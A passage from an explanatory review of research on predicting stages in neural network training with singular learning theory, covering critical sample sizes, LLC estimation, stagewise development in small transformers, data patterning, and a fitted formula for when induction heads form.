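Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their posterior weight. They repeated this for ten datasets at each n and sorted the samples by their number of corners. The most common shape changed from a pentagon to a hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.

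That agrees well with their prediction of 601. Most likely, both the sampling and the theory used the full squared error, and the ½ in the printed definition is a small error. If the sampling did use the ½, the formula's prediction was off by a factor of about two.

Even on the favourable reading, the closeness of the match is partly luck. Chen and colleagues assume that the prior supplies the leading constant, but others are just as large. Where the loss is quadratic in the directions that the data fix, the integral also contributes −λ ln 2π. This differs by −2.76 between the two polygons, which by itself would cancel the prior's 2.75. How steeply the loss curves around each polygon matters too, as does the room that the pentagon's spare arrow has to move. Near n = 600, every unit of difference in the constants shifts the predicted switch by about 55 examples. (The ln ln n term, at least,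 is zero for both polygons.)

Chance also matters at this size. A dataset of 600 examples contains the sixth feature about 100 times, give or take 9, and storing the feature reduces the loss less when it appears less often. The formula uses average losses and ignores this variation, so the last digit of its prediction, 601, is not reliable. The formula did correctly predict a switch between two named solutions at several hundred examples, with no constant fitted to earlier runs.

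Chen and colleagues could test the formula only over a limited range. Below about 400 examples, many samples were no longer close to any polygon in the catalogue. At 4,000 examples, most of the random walks stayed near the solution where they started and didn't give reliable proportions. In a smaller version of the model with five features, Chen and colleagues found the predicted switch from four corners to five.

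### From examples to training steps

A critical sample size is an amount of data, but forecasting a training run means predicting the step at which something will happen. A network usually passes through the same dataset many times, so the sample size n stays fixed throughout. Chen and colleagues trained the toy model on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, for 4,500 passes. They started it close to a four-cornered figure to make transitions easier to see, but fewer than ten of the 30 runs had any. They also ran 400 networks from starting points drawn from the posterior at n = 100.

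The networks paused at the same critical points that dominate the posterior. In a typical run, the loss stayed nearly constant while the arrows kept one of the catalogued shapes, then the arrows rearranged quickly and the loss settled at a lower value. The estimated LLC rose at each of these transitions. The researchers could therefore use a list of mathematically derived critical points to tell which structures to expect during training and the loss of each plateau.

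The formula did not predict which transitions would occur. No pentagon turned into a hexagon in any of the runs, although the formula predicts the timing of that transition best in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. The posterior depends on how many good parameter settings each region contains, regardless of how far apart the regions are. But gradient descent has to move from one region to the other, and a ridge of high loss between them can stop it.

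Some networks instead moved from the pentagon to a variant in which the sixth arrow has no length and the sixth output is a constant 1/12. This variant has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, 0.0618. With these values, the formula gives a critical sample size of about 1,600, yet the networks made the move while training on 1,000 examples. At that size the formula ranks the hexagon above both the pentagon and the variant, so using it to forecast training would have wrongly predicted a move to the hexagon.

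Chen and colleagues' more cautious claim, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their analysis points to a matching posterior switch for six of the eight kinds of transition seen in training. It is inconclusive for the other two, because the predicted sample sizes are so small that the answer depends on constants whose values are uncertain.

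The hypothesis is easy to satisfy. Murfet, one of the paper's co-authors, explains that when n is large, the only real requirement is that the new solution have a higher LLC than the old one. The hypothesis therefore restricts the direction of a transition, since a network that lowers its loss should become more complex, but it does not limit how long training continues before the transition happens.

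A formula containing only n, L and λ cannot predict the training step at which a transition occurs. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, smaller initial weights delay every transition without changing the data or the loss and LLC of any solution, so the formula gives the same answer for large and small initial weights.

### Free energy and waiting times

Free energy could still influence the timing when the other settings stay fixed. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this by adapting Arrhenius's law from chemistry, which says that the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross. In Lakkapragada's version, the time a network takes to go from memorizing its training data to grokking depends exponentially on the drop in free energy between the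 two states.

The main experiment trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the possible pairs. Only 168 grokked. For these, Lakkapragada plotted the logarithm of the waiting time against the change in free energy and fitted a straight line. The line sloped downward, which the paper counts as consistent with the hypothesis, but R² was low, so the line accounted for little of the variation in waiting times. The direction of the slope is not strong evidence either, because the paper's written explanation, that larger drops in free energy take longer, implies a downward slope, while its printed equation implies an upward one if its constant is positive.

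A second experiment, on 60 toy models of superposition, gave an upward slope. When Lakkapragada detected the transitions with a cruder method that did not smooth the loss curve, the slope was downward. The paper calls this result inconclusive.

Even a tighter fit would not have been a forecast. Calculating the change in free energy requires the loss and LLC from after the transition, so Lakkapragada could do it only for networks that had already grokked. The analysis leaves out the other 332, so it cannot show whether free energy distinguishes a network that will grok from one that won't. A forecaster could perhaps use typical values from earlier runs, but the relation would have to be strong enough to hold with those values in place of measured ones.

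The comparison with chemistry also points to a deeper problem, which is that reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier, and a large drop beyond the barrier does not lower it. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but it lasts because the barrier between them is so high. A high barrier may also explain the toy model's missing move from pentagon to hexagon. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the free-energy barrier between two regions of parameter space as future work, and the hypothesis cannot be properly tested without one.

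### Which basin, and when

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate the question of which solution is favored from the question of when training reaches it. They study networks whose hidden units square their input, again on modular addition. Such a network can reach near-zero training loss by memorizing the training pairs or by finding a rule that also works for new ones. Each solution sits in its own basin, a region of low loss. In their account, the LLC determines which basin the posterior prefers, and the optimizer determines when the network moves from one to the other. They explicitly decline to treat sample size as a stand-in for training time, because grokking happens on a fixed dataset.

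The formula for the critical sample size is of little use here if both solutions fit the training data equally well, because ΔL is then zero and the ratio Δλ/ΔL is undefined. In that case, the basin with the lower LLC has the lower free energy once n is large enough for the constants not to matter. That could explain why the general rule is eventually preferred, but it doesn't explain the long delay.

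Grokking also differs from the transitions in the toy model, each of which lowered the loss and raised the LLC. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move to a basin with a lower LLC, during which the loss on new data also falls. By Chen and colleagues' criterion, a move that lowers both has no Bayesian antecedent unless the constants happen to produce one. Grokking therefore fits awkwardly with their hypothesis, although it is consistent with the broader idea that learning favours simple solutions.

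The evidence for a falling LLC comes mainly from measurement. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. On average, the estimate rose to a peak while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor, then fell as that accuracy improved. Training accuracy had levelled off long before, so this change was visible in the LLC estimate but not in training accuracy. A standard measure of the loss's curvature also peaked before the network generalized, but it later rose again while the LLC kept falling, so the two measure different things.

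Their exact formulas provide less support for the ranking. For modulus p and K hidden units, the LLC of the memorizing solution is at most Kp/2, while a generalizing solution that uses all its units has an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2, nearly three times as much. The formula for memorization treats the first layer of weights as frozen, so the two formulas do not count the same parameters. Cullen and colleagues point out that the generalizing value is lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units. For that value to fall below the upper limit for memorization, the network would have to use no more than about a third of its units.

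### The missing link to gradient descent

Noise is the most promising connection between the posterior and ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent moves partly at random because it estimates the gradient from small batches. If this randomness had the exact form required for Langevin dynamics, the network would in the long run spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior weight. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses Langevin motion among solutions with the lowest possible loss. It finds a pull towards the more singular regions, and this pull grows without limit as the network approaches them. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models the late part of ordinary stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous space whose structure the learning coefficient describes, and reports experiments that support the model.

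Both results concern where a network tends to end up if it trains for long enough, but when a transition happens depends on how long the network takes to get there. A process that would eventually match the posterior may take impractically long to do so. Even the random walks that Chen and colleagues designed to sample the posterior got stuck at 4,000 examples.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to networks that learn from rewards. It associates transitions with a rapid rise in the estimated LLC and a rapid fall in regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Like the work on the small models, it describes the relation between the Bayesian theory and stagewise learning by stochastic gradient descent as conjectural.

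In September 2026, the mathematician Lionel Levine still called it "a central open question" whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, Levine (2026) proposes starting with the deep linear network, where the equations of training already have a solution. His problem, "Opposing staircases", is to prove or refute that some measure of complexity rises in steps as the loss falls in steps during training.

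The first difficulty is defining the measure, because the LLC describes a minimum, but a plateau in a deep linear network lies near a saddle. Nearby settings with a lower loss than the saddle stay within the allowance ε however small it becomes, so the volume does not shrink to zero and the definition fails. Levine suggests counting only settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and measuring how fast their volume shrinks as ε does.

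He also suggests a quick numerical check, since the standard LLC estimator will produce a number at any point, including a saddle. Such numbers need careful reading, because Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at the most degenerate figures in the toy model, and a true learning coefficient is never negative. They could correct this by adjusting the estimator to each figure, but they did not know in advance which figure would come next during a run, so they kept one estimator setting throughout and relied on the order of the estimates.

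## Small transformers whose stages were found with the local learning coefficient

Chen and colleagues could list the toy model's solutions by hand and calculate the loss and LLC of each. Nobody can do this for a transformer, even one that trains in a few hours on a single graphics card, so researchers must estimate the LLC from checkpoints and then try to work out what the network was learning at those points.

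### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

The LLC is defined using a volume in a space with one dimension per parameter. Nobody can measure that volume directly when there are millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that needs only an average loss.

By the volume law, the settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by about ε fill a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1). If a researcher samples nearby settings with probability proportional to e^(−nβε), their average excess loss is

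∫ ε^λ e^(−nβε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε) dε = λ/(nβ)

Here n is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Multiplying by nβ leaves λ, so the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at the checkpoint)

With nβ = 100, samples from the round bowl in the earlier two-parameter example have an average loss 0.01 above the minimum, which gives λ = 1. Samples from the cross have an average loss 0.0025 above it, which gives λ = 1/4.

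The samples come from a random walk that starts at the checkpoint w* and takes noisy gradient steps:

w ← w − (s/2)[nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

The gradient pulls the walk towards low loss, the γ term pulls it back towards the checkpoint, and noise with variance equal to the step size s keeps it moving. A researcher has to choose β, γ, s, and the number and length of the walks.

These choices affect the estimate. A single direction x in which the loss rises as kx² contributes nβk/(2nβk + γ). This is close to the correct value of 1/2 if the direction is steep, but close to zero if k is much smaller than γ/(nβ). The settings therefore determine how steep a direction must be before it counts, and estimates from different checkpoints are comparable only if the settings stay fixed.

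A more serious difficulty is that the LLC requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training seldom is. If the loss still slopes at the checkpoint, the walk drifts downhill to parameters with lower loss than its starting point. A constant slope of steepness g lowers the estimate by (nβg)²/γ. A larger γ reduces this error but also leaves more of the shallow directions uncounted. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once γ was large enough. They call the reason an open problem and speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current parameters are at a critical point.

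Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so the estimates can't be checked against it. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trust the order of the estimates more than their values, which seems right. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the estimate rose by about 58 over the run, whereas the true LLC would be about 1.7 million if the data determined every parameter. Much of that gap may reflect real freedom in the weights, but some of it probably comes from shallow directions that the sampler leaves out.

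### Two models and their checkpoints

The language model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no other processing layers, and about 3.4 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because earlier researchers had studied induction heads in it. Hoogland's team trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text, saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, and used every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis.

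The second model has about 52,000 parameters and learns to do linear regression within a sequence. Each sequence has its own hidden list of four random numbers, t. The model receives inputs x, also four numbers each, with outputs y = t·x plus noise, and predicts the output for the next input. Because t is new in every sequence, the model can do well only by inferring it from the earlier pairs. Training ran for 500,000 steps, with 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and another 90 concentrated near the start.

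Hoogland and colleagues divide a run into stages by fitting a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and calculating its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero. They also mark one where the LLC nearly levels off during a longer rise or fall, if the slope there is closer to zero than on either side and within a chosen tolerance. The idea comes from the free energy formula, which they apply to ordinary training only as an analogy.

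The language model's curve gave five stages:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

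The regression model also had five, four of which they could interpret:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Regression from the earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialization to inputs of typical size |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | More of the same, with many weights shrinking to zero |
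| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

The LLC changes direction at four of the eight boundaries. At the other four, including the first in each model, it only pauses, so whether they count as boundaries depends on the tolerance. The smoothing and checkpoint spacing also matter. Once someone sets these, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgment.

### Finding out what formed

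The last column of each table comes from separate measurements that Hoogland and colleagues had to find for each stage, not from the LLC. Most of these measurements depended on knowing what to look for.

For the first language stage, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs (bigrams) in the training data. The match was closest around step 900, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. They then tested whether the model used the position of each token by zeroing the position information. Before step 900 this barely changed the loss, but afterwards it raised the loss by increasing amounts. The model's loss on 1,000 common three-token sequences and 1,000 common four-token ones also fell sharply relative to its loss on other text.

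The scores for the induction circuit were measured on random sequences, which contain no ordinary language for the model to rely on. One score measures how strongly a head attends to the preceding token. Another measures how strongly a head attends from the second appearance of a token back to the first. The first score rose between steps 6,500 and 17,000 in two heads of the first layer. The second rose after step 8,500 in two heads of the second layer, and over the same period the model became much better at predicting late tokens than early ones.

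In the regression model, the average squared prediction fell to 0.1 shortly after the first boundary. The hidden numbers average zero over all sequences, so a model that ignores the earlier pairs does best by predicting zero. During the second stage, the model began to predict better when it had seen more pairs in a sequence. In the third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. At the same time, many of the weights that rescale its internal signals went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, since other weights stop affecting the output when those weights are zero.

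The researchers looked for these changes after finding the boundaries, and such a search can produce matches by chance. The risk is greater for long stages, because something is likely to change over 194,000 steps. The language model gives stronger evidence because its third stage lasts only 2,000 steps and the heads that change in it belong to a circuit already known from other models.

The LLC also missed some changes. At around step 23,000, in the middle of its second stage, the regression model stopped getting better at using the later pairs in a sequence but continued to improve on the early ones. There is no stage boundary near that step. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce plateaus in the LLC of a whole model.

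### Repeats and comparisons

The stages recurred when Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. All five language models had the first four stages, and in three of them the last stage divided further. All five regression models had the same five stages, with very little variation. Someone who had analyzed one run could probably forecast roughly what the next would do, but only if it repeated nearly the same experiment. The researchers do not claim that the stages are universal. They think, for example, that the small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens may have made the first plateau more prominent, because a larger vocabulary would make each bigram rarer.

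In the regression model, the first two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC's contribution is the later two. The LLC did better than standard measures of curvature, which showed only one of the four.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model, with less tidy results. At step 900, the same step as in the larger model, it reached its best bigram score, began to benefit from position, and started to improve on common sequences. But this was the second boundary in its LLC curve. The estimate had peaked at about step 400 and then fallen until step 900, and they did not closely investigate why. The LLC curve alone would not have shown that the boundary at 900 mattered more than the one at 400.

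### Whether the LLC moved first

Anyone can estimate the LLC at the current checkpoint of an unfinished run, but placing a boundary requires later checkpoints. A peak can be recognized only after the curve starts to fall, and a pause only after the slope steepens again. The smoothing also uses points on both sides of each checkpoint. Because the estimates are noisy, an observer at step 6,500 of the language run would have needed several more checkpoints to conclude that the LLC had turned. Even then, the observer would have known only that something about the model had changed.

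The fall in the LLC is the study's best candidate for an early warning, and it may still have come early enough to be useful. The LLC began to fall at step 6,500, and induction heads formed mainly after step 8,500, a gap of up to 2,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues also note that the fall came before a visible bump in the loss.

There are good reasons to doubt that a falling LLC forecasts induction heads, though. The LLC of the one-layer model also fell before a bump in its loss, yet that model cannot form induction heads. A rule that predicted them whenever the LLC fell would have been wrong there. In the two-layer model, previous-token heads were already forming during the fall, and someone who knew about induction could have watched those directly, as Howe later did. Hoogland and colleagues also did not fix a prediction rule in advance and test it on new runs, since they were not trying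 to forecast anything.

An even earlier sign appeared in the weights. During the second stage, the second-layer heads that later became part of the induction circuit increasingly read from the directions that the circuit's first-layer heads wrote to. This happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in where the heads attended. But the researchers measured it with a score for pairs of heads, and they knew which pairs to examine because they had already identified the circuit's heads at the end of training. An observer during the run would have had 64 possible pairs to check and no way to tell from the circuit which ones mattered, because it had not yet formed.

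Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as a way to detect changes that someone must then interpret. They call the link between geometry and development suggestive and leave the question of cause to later work. They also note that existing theories do not explain the stages in which the LLC falls. A forecaster who relied on the theory of deep linear networks or on the usual Bayesian transitions would have expected the LLC to rise at every stage, and would have been wrong about three of the ten stages.

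*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the method to networks that learn from rewards, but there the LLC rises as performance improves, so it gives no advance warning. The LLC is therefore mainly useful for detecting stages afterward, and a separate analysis is needed to identify what has formed.

### Following individual attention heads

A single LLC for the whole network cannot show where in the network a change is taking place. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC of one attention head at a time, freezing all the other weights so that the random walk moved only the weights of that head. They calculated this "refined LLC" for all 16 heads of the language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied.

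The 16 curves look much alike at the start of training and then separate, and heads that end up doing similar work have curves with similar shapes. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering program, using no information about what each head did. The groups matched the types of head they had identified by other means: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorize common combinations of tokens. In the second layer, heads with a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower values than heads that memorized many combinations.

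This comes closer to identifying what has formed, because the shape of a curve narrows down the kind of head. However, Wang and colleagues assigned the types from behaviour at the end of training and clustered curves that covered the whole run. A forecasting test would have to cut the curves off early and check whether the groups still predicted the final types. Early prediction could be difficult because, at step 8,500, several heads that later became previous-token, current-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple token combinations, so a head's behaviour at that point is a poor guide to its eventual role.

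Refined LLCs can also be measured on different kinds of data. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn to see which of the model's predictions worsened most. For this head, those predictions involved more punctuation and code-like structure, as expected. The researchers' prediction was correct and useful for interpretation, but it was about a head that had already formed.

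### Sorting lists

Another way to anticipate what will form is to look at the data. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model writes the sorted list one number at a time. At each step, attention finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written, and the model copies it.

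The model learned to sort within the first hundred or so steps, while the LLC rose quickly. The loss and the LLC then levelled off for a while, with both heads copying overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally, each head came to handle its own ranges as the LLC fell moderately, which suggests that separate ranges are a simpler solution than overlapping ones. The change also occurred without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and which many researchers consider a cause of such simplification.

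Here too, identifying the stage depended largely on a separate measurement. Urdshals and Urdshals dated the start of the division by a fall in the rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns) of the matrices that describe the two heads. They recognized the division itself by looking at which numbers each head copied.

Urdshals and Urdshals concluded from many variations of the training data that the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, and the spread of those gaps, are among the main influences on which arrangement the heads develop. This is their most useful result for forecasting. Randomly chosen lists have an average gap of about 4.7. When the researchers removed lists with wide gaps until the average was about 2.2, the model at first developed in much the same way, but later one head gradually stopped handling its share of the numbers and began to suppress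 copying, which adjusted how confidently the other head copied.

Anyone can calculate these gaps before training begins and use them, along with the results of the earlier runs, to predict whether a new model of this kind will divide the numbers or develop a suppressing head. This forecast is fitted on other runs, and it covers what will form but not when. It is also narrow, because the researchers identified the relevant property of the data only after seeing both arrangements, and other tasks have no obvious equivalent of the gap between sorted numbers.

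### Changing the data to change what forms

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ask how to choose training data that will produce a particular structure. They start from susceptibilities, which measure how a small change in the data would alter the landscape around a trained network.

For a single attention head, let φ be the rise in loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. A random walk like the one for the LLC gives many nearby settings of the network. The head's susceptibility to a particular token in the text is

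χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on that token, L is the average loss over all the data, and the covariance runs over the sampled settings. Apart from a constant factor, χ is the rate at which the average of φ would change if that token counted slightly more in the training data. The same samples provide this number for every token, so nobody has to retrain the network to test each possible change.

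Collecting the numbers for every head and token in a matrix gives a linear rule:

dμ = χ dh

Here dh lists small changes in how much each token counts, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the averages for the heads. Wang and Murfet use a generalized inverse of the matrix to find the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired change in those averages. A singular value decomposition, the same tool that splits a linear network's data into modes, shows which patterns of tokens go with which patterns of heads. In the small language model, the second strongest pattern of tokens consists largely of repeated text, and it goes with the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model.

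They tested this by training 16 new models of the same design, four for each of four weightings. Tokens with a strong repeated-text score counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual in the loss. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and more strongly than usual, and the models with a weight of four often had three instead of one or two. Suppressing repeated text also changed how the heads responded to other features of the text, including numbers and word endings.

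The results match Wang and Murfet's expectations about whether the heads would form earlier or later than in the ordinary models. The linear rule contains no training time, so it could not predict by how many steps. It is also unclear how much the susceptibilities added, because someone with no knowledge of them could have guessed the direction of every result. Induction heads continue repeated text, and Howe found that his models never learned induction when he removed all repetition from the data. A comparison with a simple rule that reweights every repeated pair of tokens would show whether the more elaborate method does better.

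The prediction in a second experiment is less obvious. The task, which Wang and Murfet took from earlier work, is to decide whether a string of parentheses is properly nested. A transformer can solve it by checking the nesting or by checking only that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The training data leave out every string on which these rules disagree, so both fit the data perfectly. Omitted strings such as ")(" can then be used to test which rule a model has learned, because the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule does not.

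Since both rules have the same loss, the Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 models that had learned one rule, the other, or something in between, and looked for training strings that should raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. They made two new datasets with extra strings of these kinds and trained 100 new models on each, as well as on the original.

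| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are almost nested | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra strings with almost equal counts | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means that a model checks the nesting. The almost-nested strings had the intended effect, and all 100 models learned to count. The other dataset moved the models towards nesting, as Wang and Murfet intended, but not for the reason they predicted. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the rule, which holds only for very small changes. They also treat the inference from the posterior to gradient descent as a hypothesis.

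This is a prediction about what will form, tested on models trained after the researchers chose the data. It is impressive because both rules classify every added string identically. It still belongs with the forecasts fitted on other runs, because Wang and Murfet already knew both rules, had trained models that learned each one, and predicted a shift in the proportion of runs that would learn each rule. On the original data, the method would not predict which rule a particular new model would learn, or when.

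Both experiments apply the change from the first step of training and base it on measurements from models that had already finished training. Wang and Murfet plan an online version that would measure susceptibilities and adjust the data during a run. If this worked before a structure appeared, it could give early warning of the structure as well as control it. For an unfamiliar structure, however, the method would need to identify the relevant pattern of heads in advance. In the language model, the induction heads' response to repeated text grew only as the heads were forming.

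## Induction heads and a formula for when they form

Induction heads predict B when they see A again after an earlier A B. Wang and Murfet could change when these heads form but could not predict when they would. However, there is a formula for calculating the timing from two ordinary training settings.

### Finding the heads and scoring them

Researchers at Anthropic first found induction heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers by working out from the weights what each head computed. That analysis is much harder in large models, so in March 2022 Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by their behaviour. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time the sequence appeared, and made that token a more likely prediction.

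"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also examines which predictions changed during the transition, using the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Anyone who can forecast when induction heads will form can therefore also forecast some new mistakes. Other consequences are harder to foresee from the definition of an induction head. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test for induction heads also matched words across English, French and German.

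The usual measure of formation is the prefix-matching score, which covers the attention half of the definition. For a random sequence of n tokens shown twice, it is

PS = (1/n) Σ A(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head at position i gives to position j. If the sequence is K Q M R T, the second K is at position 6, and the score counts the attention it gives to position 2, where Q followed the first K. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly over a long sequence scores close to 0. Aoyama and colleagues used sequences of 50 tokens, or half the context if that was shorter, and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

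### Reading dates off 35 runs

As late as April 2024, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that relatively little was known about how induction heads emerge. Aoyama and Wilcox had also seen the timing vary widely in earlier work, with the heads forming anywhere between 64 million and 2 billion tokens into training.

To find out what affects when induction heads form, Aoyama and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, on a billion tokens of English web text. They published the results in November 2025 and later revised them. Most of the runs used a two-layer model with 50 million parameters. In one series, they fixed the context length at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences. In another, they fixed the batch size at 16 and varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They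 also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, each with seven combinations of settings.

With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no head scored above chance, so they left out those three runs. They added six public Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, which brought the total to 35 models.

The emergence date is the first bend in the line fitted to each model's score, where the flat start gives way to the rise. A linear regression on the logarithms of the dates and settings then gave

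U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates (training steps) before the heads emerge, B the batch size and C the context size. The numerator is about 574,000.

If B = 16 and C = 1,024, then 16^0.37 is 2.79 and 1,024^0.62 is 73.5, so the denominator is 205 and U is about 2,800. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should emerge after about 46 million tokens. With the Pythia settings (B = 1,024 and C = 2,048), the denominator is about 1,470 and U is about 390. Each update then uses 2.1 million tokens, so the heads should emerge after about 0.8 billion tokens.

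The second run needs a seventh as many updates as the first but 18 times as many tokens. Both fitted exponents lie between 0, the value if only the number of updates mattered, and 1, the value if only the number of tokens mattered. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23 per cent and raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent. This helps to explain why earlier dates, given in tokens, differed so much.

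### How well the formula fits

The predicted and observed dates have a correlation of 0.986 when both are in tokens. Using tokens makes the fit look better, because converting updates to tokens multiplies both of a model's dates by the same known number, B × C. Aoyama and colleagues also used cross-validation, a harder test, in which they split the models into five groups and predicted the dates in each group with constants estimated from the other four. The formula accounted for between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation. This is a good result, but the held-out models were similar to those used to estimate the constants. The six Pythia models, for example, all have the same batch and context size.

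They also repeated six combinations of settings with two more random seeds. They give the average dates as what appear to be base-10 logarithms, and converting these to updates allows a direct comparison with the formula:

| Batch size | Context size | Formula | Average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
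| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Results vary little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 to 16 per cent. The formula's errors are larger, up to 37 per cent, and are systematic. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 shortened the wait for induction heads by a factor of 3.3, compared with 2.2 in the formula. Raising it again to 512 shortened the wait by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 1.7. The effect of context size flattens in the same way. The true relation therefore seems to be a curve on logarithmic axes, whereas the formula gives a straight line, so its forecasts will probably be too early for large batches and long contexts. Aoyama and colleagues also noticed the flattening for batch size, and suspect that larger batches eventually stop making the heads form earlier.

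The Pythia models give some support to this. Howe found induction almost absent in five of them at update 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, whereas the formula predicts that the rise starts at update 390. Fitting the formula only to the six repeated settings, without Pythia, gives average constants of 13.54, 0.47 and 0.59, which predict a start at about update 330 for Pythia. The comparison is rough because Howe used his own measure of induction. Still, an error of perhaps a factor of one and a half is respectable for a forecast from models trained with far smaller batches.

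Adding model size to the regression made no significant difference (p = 0.966). This does not show that size has no effect, because the confidence interval for a model ten times larger runs from forming the heads 26 per cent sooner to forming them 33 per cent later. In addition, all the models above 350 million parameters are from Pythia, whose checkpoints in this period are a factor of two apart. The paper describes the law as holding over more than three orders of magnitude in model size and five in tokens per update, but the ranges it reports are factors of about 140 and 4,000.

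### What the formula leaves out

The formula, which was fitted on other runs, forecasts when induction heads will form and assumes that they will. It also has no term for the learning rate. In all the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves, the rate rose to a peak of 0.0005 during the first 1 per cent of training and then declined. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before every transition. Something similar probably happens in a transformer, in which case anyone using a different rate would need at least a new constant in the numerator. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, could affect the exponents too, and Aoyama and colleagues do not name one in their list of training settings.

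Architecture also affects the timing. Olsson and colleagues modified their transformers so that each attention head could blend what it reads at one token with what it reads at the token before, which is part of what a previous-token head does. With this change, one-layer models could use earlier text in a way they normally can't, and deeper models gained this ability sooner than usual. The formula would predict the same time for the modified and ordinary versions.

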